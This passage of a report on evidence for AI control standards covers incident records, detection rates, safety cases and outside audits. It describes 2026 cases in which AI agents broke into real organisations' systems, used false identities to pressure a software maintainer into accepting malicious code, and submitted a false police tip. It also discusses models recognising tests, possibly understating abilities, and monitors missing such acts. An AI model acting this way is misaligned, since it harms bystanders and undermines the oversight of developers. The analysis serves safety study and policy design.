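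Developers could also test auditors on faults that arose by accident. OpenAI has at least two candidates, the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The test would need auditors, human or AI, who did not already know what was wrong with these models. Comparing their success rate on accidental faults with their rate on planted ones would show how much to discount results such as AuditBench's. Two cases are far too few for this comparison, and even 20 would give only a rough answer. If auditors found 12 of 20 accidental faults, the 95% interval for their true success rate would run from about 39% to 78%.

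## Records of how deployed systems behave

Accidental faults turn up mostly when AI systems act on the outside world. Field records are the logs, complaints and incident reports from this activity. They cover real tasks involving real money and bystanders, so nobody has to argue that a simulation was realistic enough. They can also include failures that no tester had imagined. For example, Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether its targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic learned how badly its models could behave in that situation only after the models had broken into real organisations' systems.

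These records are hard to turn into a failure rate. They usually lack a denominator, because people record a failed payment but not the thousands that succeeded. They also lack a comparison group, so if failures rise after an update, the cause could be the update, harder tasks, or customers who have started checking more carefully. And they are incomplete, because nobody can record a failure that goes unnoticed.

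The best-documented cases of 2026 come from tests and internal use rather than from customers. They still count as field evidence because the models acted on real websites, companies and people. But the models in the cybersecurity tests lacked some of the safeguards in customers' versions, so the cases are weak evidence of how often released products fail.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which models had entered the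 systems of three organisations without permission. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The first review missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

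Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In each test, a model was told to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised that its target was real.

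By September, investigators had rerun the models from points partway through the incidents, changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems then ran. In the reruns, clearer signs that the environment was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped by itself usually carried on in the reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic also regrets relying so much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

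The revision matters for standards because a rule about network settings might be enough if the July account were right, while the September account calls for tests of the model as well. The reruns also gave evidence of how often the behavior occurs, which a single incident can't show.

In response, Anthropic introduced live monitors that can block a model's actions, made its test environments more secure, and set requirements for outside partners, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In one of the tests it also built based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. When Anthropic recreated the software-package incident in a simulation, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore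 cautious about applying the results to real systems.

### The AI Security Institute's July test

AISI found its own incident much faster. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for at most three days. But AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything designed to watch the agents.

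AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to test the models at their most capable. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

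AISI said the causes included the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, and a faulty prompt that sometimes made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring and checks that every task can be solved as intended.

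According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs. These runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. One bad run may have caused several others, so the uncertainty about the true rate is wider than the 95% interval of about 11% to 35% that independent runs would give.

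AISI published a replay study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October. When researchers told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Testing under a standard that only required asking a model about right and wrong would therefore have missed the problem. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

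### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder behaviour, in which Claude exploited basic software flaws, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic found these cases in a review that began in July, according to Sizov's *Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and attributes most cases to persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

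In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming it might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

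That was 81 days after the event. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and will keep it off until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training.

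Delays of this length distort any estimate of a trend. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and a developer finds two of them by the end of the same month and two more in each month that follows. At the end of June, its records would show the following:

| Month of incident | Incidents that happened | Incidents found by the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| March | 10 | 8 |
| April | 10 | 6 |
| May | 10 | 4 |
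| June | 10 | 2 |

Incidents seem to have fallen by three quarters, although nothing has changed. If the developer had replaced its model in May, the new model would look much safer than the old one. Insurers face the same problem with claims that arrive late, and correct for it using past delays. AI developers could do the same if every incident report gave the dates when the incident happened and when it was discovered. This correction still leaves out incidents that nobody ever finds, and the false tip would probably have been one of them without Anthropic's review.

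### What a failure rate would need

If people observe $k$ incidents in $N$ comparable runs, and detect a share $d$ of all incidents, the estimated rate is

$$r = \frac{k}{dN}.$$

Suppose a company's payment agent handles two million comparable tasks, and its monitors find 12 unauthorised payments. If the monitors catch 30% of such payments, the true number is about 40, or one in 50,000 tasks. Without the correction, the company would report one in 167,000. If it knows only that the detection rate $d$ is between 10% and 60%, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 17,000 to one in 100,000, before allowing for chance. If it finds no incidents, the $3/n$ bound becomes $3/(dN)$, which is ten times weaker when the monitors catch only a tenth of the failures.

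The choice of $N$ matters even more. Three denominators from the 2026 incidents give very different results:

| What was counted | Runs with unauthorised actions | Total | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs of one challenge | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Runs in Anthropic's first review | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts in Anthropic's later search | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

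All of AISI's runs combined a difficult task with open internet access, while in most of the 481 million transcripts the models had much less opportunity to fail in this way, so these figures don't mean that the models behaved thousands of times worse at AISI. A developer can also make its systems look safer by adding uneventful runs to the total. A standard should therefore define a comparable run in advance, for example as one in which an agent had internet access and could not finish its task within the rules.

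Detection is harder to measure, but it can help to have two teams search the same records separately. If the second team finds 20 incidents and the first had found 15 of them, the first team's detection rate is about 75%. Anthropic's first review found three of the four incidents that its later search found, which also gives 75%, but with only four incidents the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. Both searches used AI to read transcripts, so they may have missed the same incidents.

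The other method is to plant realistic fake incidents in the logs and count how many the monitors find. If they find 80 of 100, the interval for $d$ runs from about 71% to 87%. This works only if the fakes are as hard to spot as the real incidents. Anthropic did something similar when it tested its new monitors on the actual incidents. One type of monitor would have caught the others but missed the Mythos 5 case, which worries Anthropic most. A single average for $d$ can be misleading because the worst failures may be the hardest to detect. METR has judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is another reason to measure $d$ instead of assuming it.

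### How aviation and medicine collect reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

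The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects and shares warnings about safety problems. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. People are more willing to admit mistakes to NASA than to the regulator, which can punish them. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is, since reporting is voluntary. Aviation calculates accident rates from compulsory accident reports and records of hours flown.

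Incident reporting systems can miss most harmful events. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with an independent review of Medicare patients' records, and found that the hospitals' systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Staff often didn't recognise an event as something they should report. A hospital may therefore have many reports because its staff are careful about reporting, not because it is more dangerous. Similarly, Anthropic's list of incidents is long partly because it searched hard for them, and a competitor that has disclosed none may not have looked.

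### What AI developers have to report

AI has no equivalent of the NASA system. Much of what the public knows comes from companies' voluntary disclosures, including six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that OpenAI published in September 2026, according to Fortune. Public collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor, draw mainly on news coverage, so they show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. They could not have included the false police tip before Anthropic disclosed it.

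Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act sets a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

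California's definition would probably exclude every incident described above. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but the agent in AISI's test deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer, and the attempt failed. The EU's definition of serious incidents is broader, but its rules exclude models used only for research and development before they reach the market, so they may not cover an incident like the one involving Anthropic's internal research model.

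These deadlines also start only when a developer discovers or becomes aware of an incident. A company that takes seven months to notice an intrusion and reports it the next day has met the deadline, so the rules do little to encourage companies to look for incidents. A control standard could set a minimum detection rate, checked with planted incidents, and a maximum delay between an incident and its discovery. It could also require companies to report failures that caused no harm, and give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties.

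### Learning before a serious loss of control

Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from each crash. This approach won't work for loss of control in the strict sense, because there may be no chance to correct the standard afterwards. A field record without any such event is also weak evidence, because it covers only existing models.

Near misses can help researchers estimate the risk of accidents that are too rare to give a reliable rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied them since 1979, long before it had enough reactor accidents to calculate a rate. When a plant has a fault, analysts take what failed as given and estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. AISI's incident could be analysed in the same way. If maintainers would accept such malicious code one time in ten, 20 attempts a year would succeed about twice.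 Researchers could estimate the acceptance rate by giving consenting maintainers a mix of sound and faulty code. The calculation is most useful for showing which safeguard matters most. In this incident it was an alert volunteer, and AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow.

The method has two weaknesses when applied to loss of control. First, it covers only the routes to disaster that appear in the near misses. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, so researchers can learn a good deal from them about reckless persistence but little about a model that secretly pursues its own aims. Second, people record only the near misses they notice. The recorded number would fall if agents became safer, but also if they became better at hiding their actions, so a falling count is reassuring only if the detection rate has held steady.

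Staged release creates evidence more deliberately. A developer first gives a model to a few users, with limits on what it can do, and expands access only if the results are good. Suppose a stage of $n$ tasks passes with no recorded failure, and the next stage is $g$ times as large. Using the corrected bound, the number of failures in the next stage could be as high as

$$gn \times \frac{3}{dn} = \frac{3g}{d}.$$

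With stages that grow tenfold and a detection rate of 50%, that is 60 failures. The size of the first stage cancels out, so starting small doesn't reduce this number. The developer can reduce it by expanding more slowly or detecting more failures, and can reduce the damage by limiting the harm from each failure. For example, a $100 cap on each payment would limit the loss from 60 wrong payments to $6,000.

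Each stage also has to last longer than failures take to surface. If failures often take 81 days to surface, a two-week trial will miss most of them. Waiting three months at every stage would be expensive for companies that replace their models within months, which gives them a commercial reason to improve detection. The first stage has to begin before public release, with tests and internal use, because that is where the 2026 incidents happened. The method works only while the developer can still withdraw the model. Before each expansion, a standard should therefore require proof that people can stop the system at its new scale, including any tasks it has already handed to other agents.

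## Safety cases and outside reviews that combine the evidence

A developer deciding whether to give a model more work may have a proof about its gateway, test results, a few experiments and some months of logs. None of these alone can establish whether the model is safe enough, and they may conflict. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

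### How to build a safety case

The top claim has to be specific enough that it could be proven wrong. "The model is safe" is too vague. A developer might instead claim that one version of a model, used inside the company and sold with a stated set of tools, is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment in the next six months. Misalignment here means that the model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

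The developer then splits the claim into sub-claims. Each needs evidence, the assumptions that connect the evidence to the sub-claim, and an answer to the best-known counter-arguments. Three branches could support this top claim:

| Branch | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | The model could not cause a catastrophe if it tried | Failures on tasks that a catastrophe would require | Testers brought out its full ability | It may have understated its ability |
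| Benign tendencies | The model would not try | Propensity tests, audits, study of its training | It behaves in use as it does in tests | It may recognise the tests |
| Working safeguards | People or software would stop it in time | Detection rates on planted incidents, proofs about the gateway | Monitors run wherever the model does | A stronger model may get past monitors that caught weaker ones |

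The branches follow a scheme that Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their scheme includes a fourth branch for much more powerful systems, in which developers defer to AI advisers that have proved credible. Every branch also depends on the claims that the developer's list of routes to catastrophe is complete and that the evidence concerns the version in use.

A safety case has to spell out the reasoning that connects its evidence to its claim, because the same evidence can support very different conclusions. Suppose monitors catch 80% of planted incidents. If a catastrophe would take five unauthorised steps, and the monitors have an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the model gets through all five about once in 3,000 attempts. If one step is enough, it gets through once in five. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that skips this reasoning and attaches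 evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

### How doubt accumulates

The limited-capability branch holds only if four things are true. A catastrophe must require a skill on the developer's list, the tests must measure those skills, the testers must have brought out the model's full ability, and customers' tools must not make it much more able. If the developer is 95% confident of each, and the four are independent, its confidence in all of them together is

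$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81.$$

The developer may not know how the four are related. But the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so confidence in all four is at least

$$1 - 4 \times 0.05 = 0.80.$$

If a safety case depends on four sub-claims, each held with 95% confidence, confidence in the whole argument is at most 95%, and it is that high only if all four would be false in the same circumstances. With 20 necessary sub-claims at 95%, confidence is 36% if they are independent, and the guaranteed minimum is zero. To guarantee 99% confidence in a four-part argument, the developer needs 99.75% confidence in each part, which is more than most of the evidence about AI models can support.

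The 81% is confidence in the argument, not the probability that the model is safe. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong. If the argument has a 19% chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1%, this adds a risk of about 0.2%. The developer would then have to justify the 1%, usually without data to estimate it.

Alternative branches reduce doubt because the safety case needs only one of them to hold. If three branches are independent and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. But a single cause can make all three wrong. A model that recognised tests and behaved differently in them could understate its abilities, appear benign, and give the monitors only clumsy misbehaviour to catch. If such a common cause has a 5% chance of occurring, and the rest of each branch's 10% risk is independent,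 the chance that all three are wrong is about 5%, 50 times as high as for fully independent branches.

Safeguards also depend directly on the model's capability, because a monitor only has to be good enough for the model it watches. A developer can't treat limited capability and working safeguards as separate protections if the safeguards work only because the model is weak. The developer can make the branches more independent by using different kinds of evidence. For example, a proof that the gateway blocks unlisted addresses holds whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

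### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a real argument of this kind, developed from an earlier pilot. The pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report covers models up to 15 July 2026 and raises the misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

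The argument has eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Three concern the models' tendencies. Anthropic expects little harm from known faults or from unknown severe faults that appear only in particular situations, and it thinks unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Two claims concern safeguards, and the last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

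The argument is weakest for a model that is pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm in that case. To cover it, the argument depends heavily on the models' limited covert capabilities and on such misalignment being very unlikely.

Anthropic supports its verdict that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four sub-claims. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes and its study of how it trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely". No sub-claim justifies "very unlikely" alone, so the verdict depends on how much the four overlap. Suppose each would reduce an even chance of misalignment to one in five. Together they would reduce it to about 0.4% if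 they were independent, but it would stay at 20% if they all rested on the same tests. They probably overlap a lot, because confidence in earlier models also rests partly on tests that those models may have recognised as tests. Evaluation awareness was already the main disagreement when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes or could change suddenly with scale. The report also discloses lapses that bear on the argument. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights one in which agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, which contradicts the assumption that monitors run wherever the model does. In another, training exposed the models' written reasoning to grading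 pressure, which can teach a model to write what the grader rewards and so make its reasoning weaker evidence of its aims. In a separate section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its protective classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months.

### METR's review

METR published its review of the misalignment argument on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) a year earlier, METR also had an internal review, written answers to its questions and interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the 2026 review but did neither. METR made only minor changes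 in response to Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems also weaken the case that the models have benign tendencies.

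Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, which is a more basic problem than disagreement over the rating. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the method correctly rates a low risk as "low" 95% of the time. If the method also rates a high risk as "low" 60% of the time, a "low" rating reduces the reader's estimate only to 14%. If it makes that mistake 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 3%. Developers could estimate these error rates by applying the whole method to models with planted faults.

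METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May on Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was convinced by evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

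A reviewer can consistently agree with a conclusion and reject the argument for it, and METR was right to report the two separately. But the argument matters more for a control standard, because the developer has to decide on release before the later evidence exists. A good outcome is partly luck if the same weak argument would also have led the developer to release a dangerous model.

### Why an argument from limited capability expires

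If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, every stronger model weakens the safety case. Suppose the chance that a model has the skills to cause a catastrophe is 2% now and doubles with each new model. After four more models, it is 32%. To keep the overall risk constant, the chance that a model with those skills would use them and get past the safeguards would have to fall to a sixteenth of its current level. The real increase might be slower, or it might come in a single jump. Either way, models' tendencies and the safeguards have to improve before models gain these skills, because after that a flaw in either could be catastrophic.

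The evidence for limited capability is also getting weaker. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on its remaining mistakes, the trend from earlier models and limited information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. A test can support a claim of inability only while the model still fails it, so developers need a steady supply of harder tasks.

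Thresholds are meant to warn developers before the argument fails, but reviewers may find out late that a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review was published on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is long enough for a developer to train and release a successor.

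A standard could therefore give each inability claim an expiry date, or end it automatically when a new model succeeds at tasks the old one failed. It could also require the developer to show in advance what evidence about the model's tendencies and safeguards will replace the claim. METR's review suggests Anthropic does not have that evidence yet.

### What older safety engineering has to offer

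Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases instead justify deploying a finished model. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do test engines, for example by simulating bird strikes, but each test is one step in a longer argument.

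They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes. In the best-known example, a British Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case completed the year before should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a year without a disaster as evidence that the next model will be safe too.

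The proponents had anticipated part of this criticism. Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment, but noted that developers could adapt their framework for deciding whether to continue training. Marie Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed steps throughout a system's life. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues also covered development, and listed the question of how far current training encourages deception as an open problem. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge all this but consider it too limited. They also object to dividing the work into pieces such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

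Proponents could also reply, correctly, that AI developers have to rely more on tests than engineers do, because engineers choose every part of an engine, whereas training produces a model whose workings nobody designed. But developers do choose the training data, what the grader rewards and whether to apply grading pressure to the model's reasoning. A safety case can record these choices, the risks they created and the alternatives the developer rejected. Anthropic's August report does some of this in its sub-claim about training, so the criticism fits it less well than it fits the earlier papers, although that sub-claim is among the weakest in the argument.

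A second dispute is whether standards should prescribe the safety argument itself. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning successful safety arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases belong to a different kind of regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and each operator argues how its own system meets it. Prescribing the argument would encourage developers to fill in a template. But an argument with no fixed parts would be hard to audit, and developers could choose whatever evidence suited them. A standard can avoid both problems by fixing the measurements, such as a minimum detection rate on planted incidents, and leaving developers to argue why those results make their own system safe enough.

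Clymer and colleagues also proposed that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Pairing the two still seems worth trying for AI. A developer that has already decided to release a model has little reason to look for the best argument against releasing it, so someone else should look for it.

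Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes the more radical objection that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. This is a real danger when people start from the conclusion. But developers still have to combine the evidence to make a decision, and a written argument lets others find its weak steps.

### What outside reviewers need to see

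A reviewer who can only send a model prompts cannot check much of the developer's argument. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that such access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors with access to the model's weights can examine its internal computations, search for failures more efficiently and retrain copies to bring out hidden abilities. Access to training records and internal test results also lets them look for the causes of failures and see which tests the developer left out.

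Apollo's later experience supports the argument. When Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model's outputs frequently mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo and OpenAI's study of reward-seeking went much further because the researchers could retrain saved versions of o3, which no customer can do. However, deeper access exposes trade secrets and makes theft of the model's weights more likely.

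Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much trust an audit deserves, consisting of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
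- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 goes further in both respects, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out material deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

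METR's October review fell short of AAL-2 because it relied on a single document that Anthropic had written. The review still has value, but this reliance limits what METR's agreement can add to Anthropic's own judgement. Even AAL-4 would establish only that the company was honest, and it could still be wrong about a model that behaves differently in tests than in deployment.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, and to attach conditions to their findings so that the findings lapse when an assumption stops being true. METR tried a version of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. Afterwards, METR (2026) concluded that, for misalignment, periodically assessing a company was much more promising than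 assessing one model at its public release.

### What the public can learn from a review

An outside reviewer may see more evidence than the public does. For its November work on automated research, METR received a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

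*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case where the private information mattered. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but it concealed how close to a factor of 2 the company thought it was, and outsiders learned this only because a reviewer had read both versions.

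Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the current emphasis on verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that none of them covers all the important questions about loss of control. Cotra therefore recommends that outside groups spend less effort checking safety cases and more on investigating open questions and publishing their evidence. Other companies could then try to reproduce the results, and outside scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

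This is a good argument about broad claims, such as "unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", but it is less convincing for narrow ones. An auditor can already check whether monitors cover every internal agent, or what share of planted incidents the monitors catch. Those checks would have been useful at Anthropic, where some agents ran without monitoring. Companies should publish enough about the method and results for others to repeat the checks, even if they keep the logs private.

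### Independence and competence

Auditors also have to be free to reach conclusions that the company dislikes. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

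METR has published criticism of Anthropic despite these ties, but readers can't tell whether it would have been harsher without them. Whatever METR writes, it still lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, which the bank can't dismiss. The veto in the October review raised a related problem, even though Anthropic didn't use it. When a company can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones may give too positive a picture, and outsiders can't count the missing ones. A standard could require companies to register each review before it begins, so that outsiders would know if one went unpublished.

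Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that keep companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want alternatives to having the audited company pay. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, though several of these rules would restrict their own work.

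An auditor's competence is hard to judge from outside, because a report that finds nothing looks the same whether the auditor was thorough or careless. An accreditation body could put candidates through auditing exercises with planted faults and publish their results. Candidates would also need to show that they can assess a company's security and management. Few organisations have all these skills, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia.

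### Something to audit against

Desai, the critic of the White House accord whose firm sells audits, complains that auditors themselves have no standard to meet. The complaint does not depend on this commercial interest, because a company can choose a lenient audit and its customers cannot tell it from a rigorous one.

US financial auditing had a similar problem until 2002, when Congress responded to the Enron and WorldCom frauds by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can bar them from doing those audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. It could enforce rules on independence and record-keeping from the start, since other industries have similar rules.

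The new body could not make an unreliable test reliable. Financial auditors check accounts against long-established accounting rules, but AI auditors have no accepted method for deciding whether a model is misaligned. If the new body set detailed technical rules now, auditors might keep applying them after models had outgrown the tests. It could instead require every audit report to separate the claims the auditor verified from those on which it only gave an opinion, and to state the evidence and error rate behind each. A report on the August argument could list the share of agents under monitoring as verified, but it would have to list the claim that the models have no unknown pervasive misalignment as opinion.

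## Expert surveys and consensus reports on which research comes first

Turning an auditor's opinion into a verified claim takes research, and nobody can fund all of it at once, so funders have to choose whether better tests, auditing exercises, proofs or incident records come first. Experts have tried to settle the order by scoring research areas and by negotiating a text they can all accept.

### A survey of 53 experts

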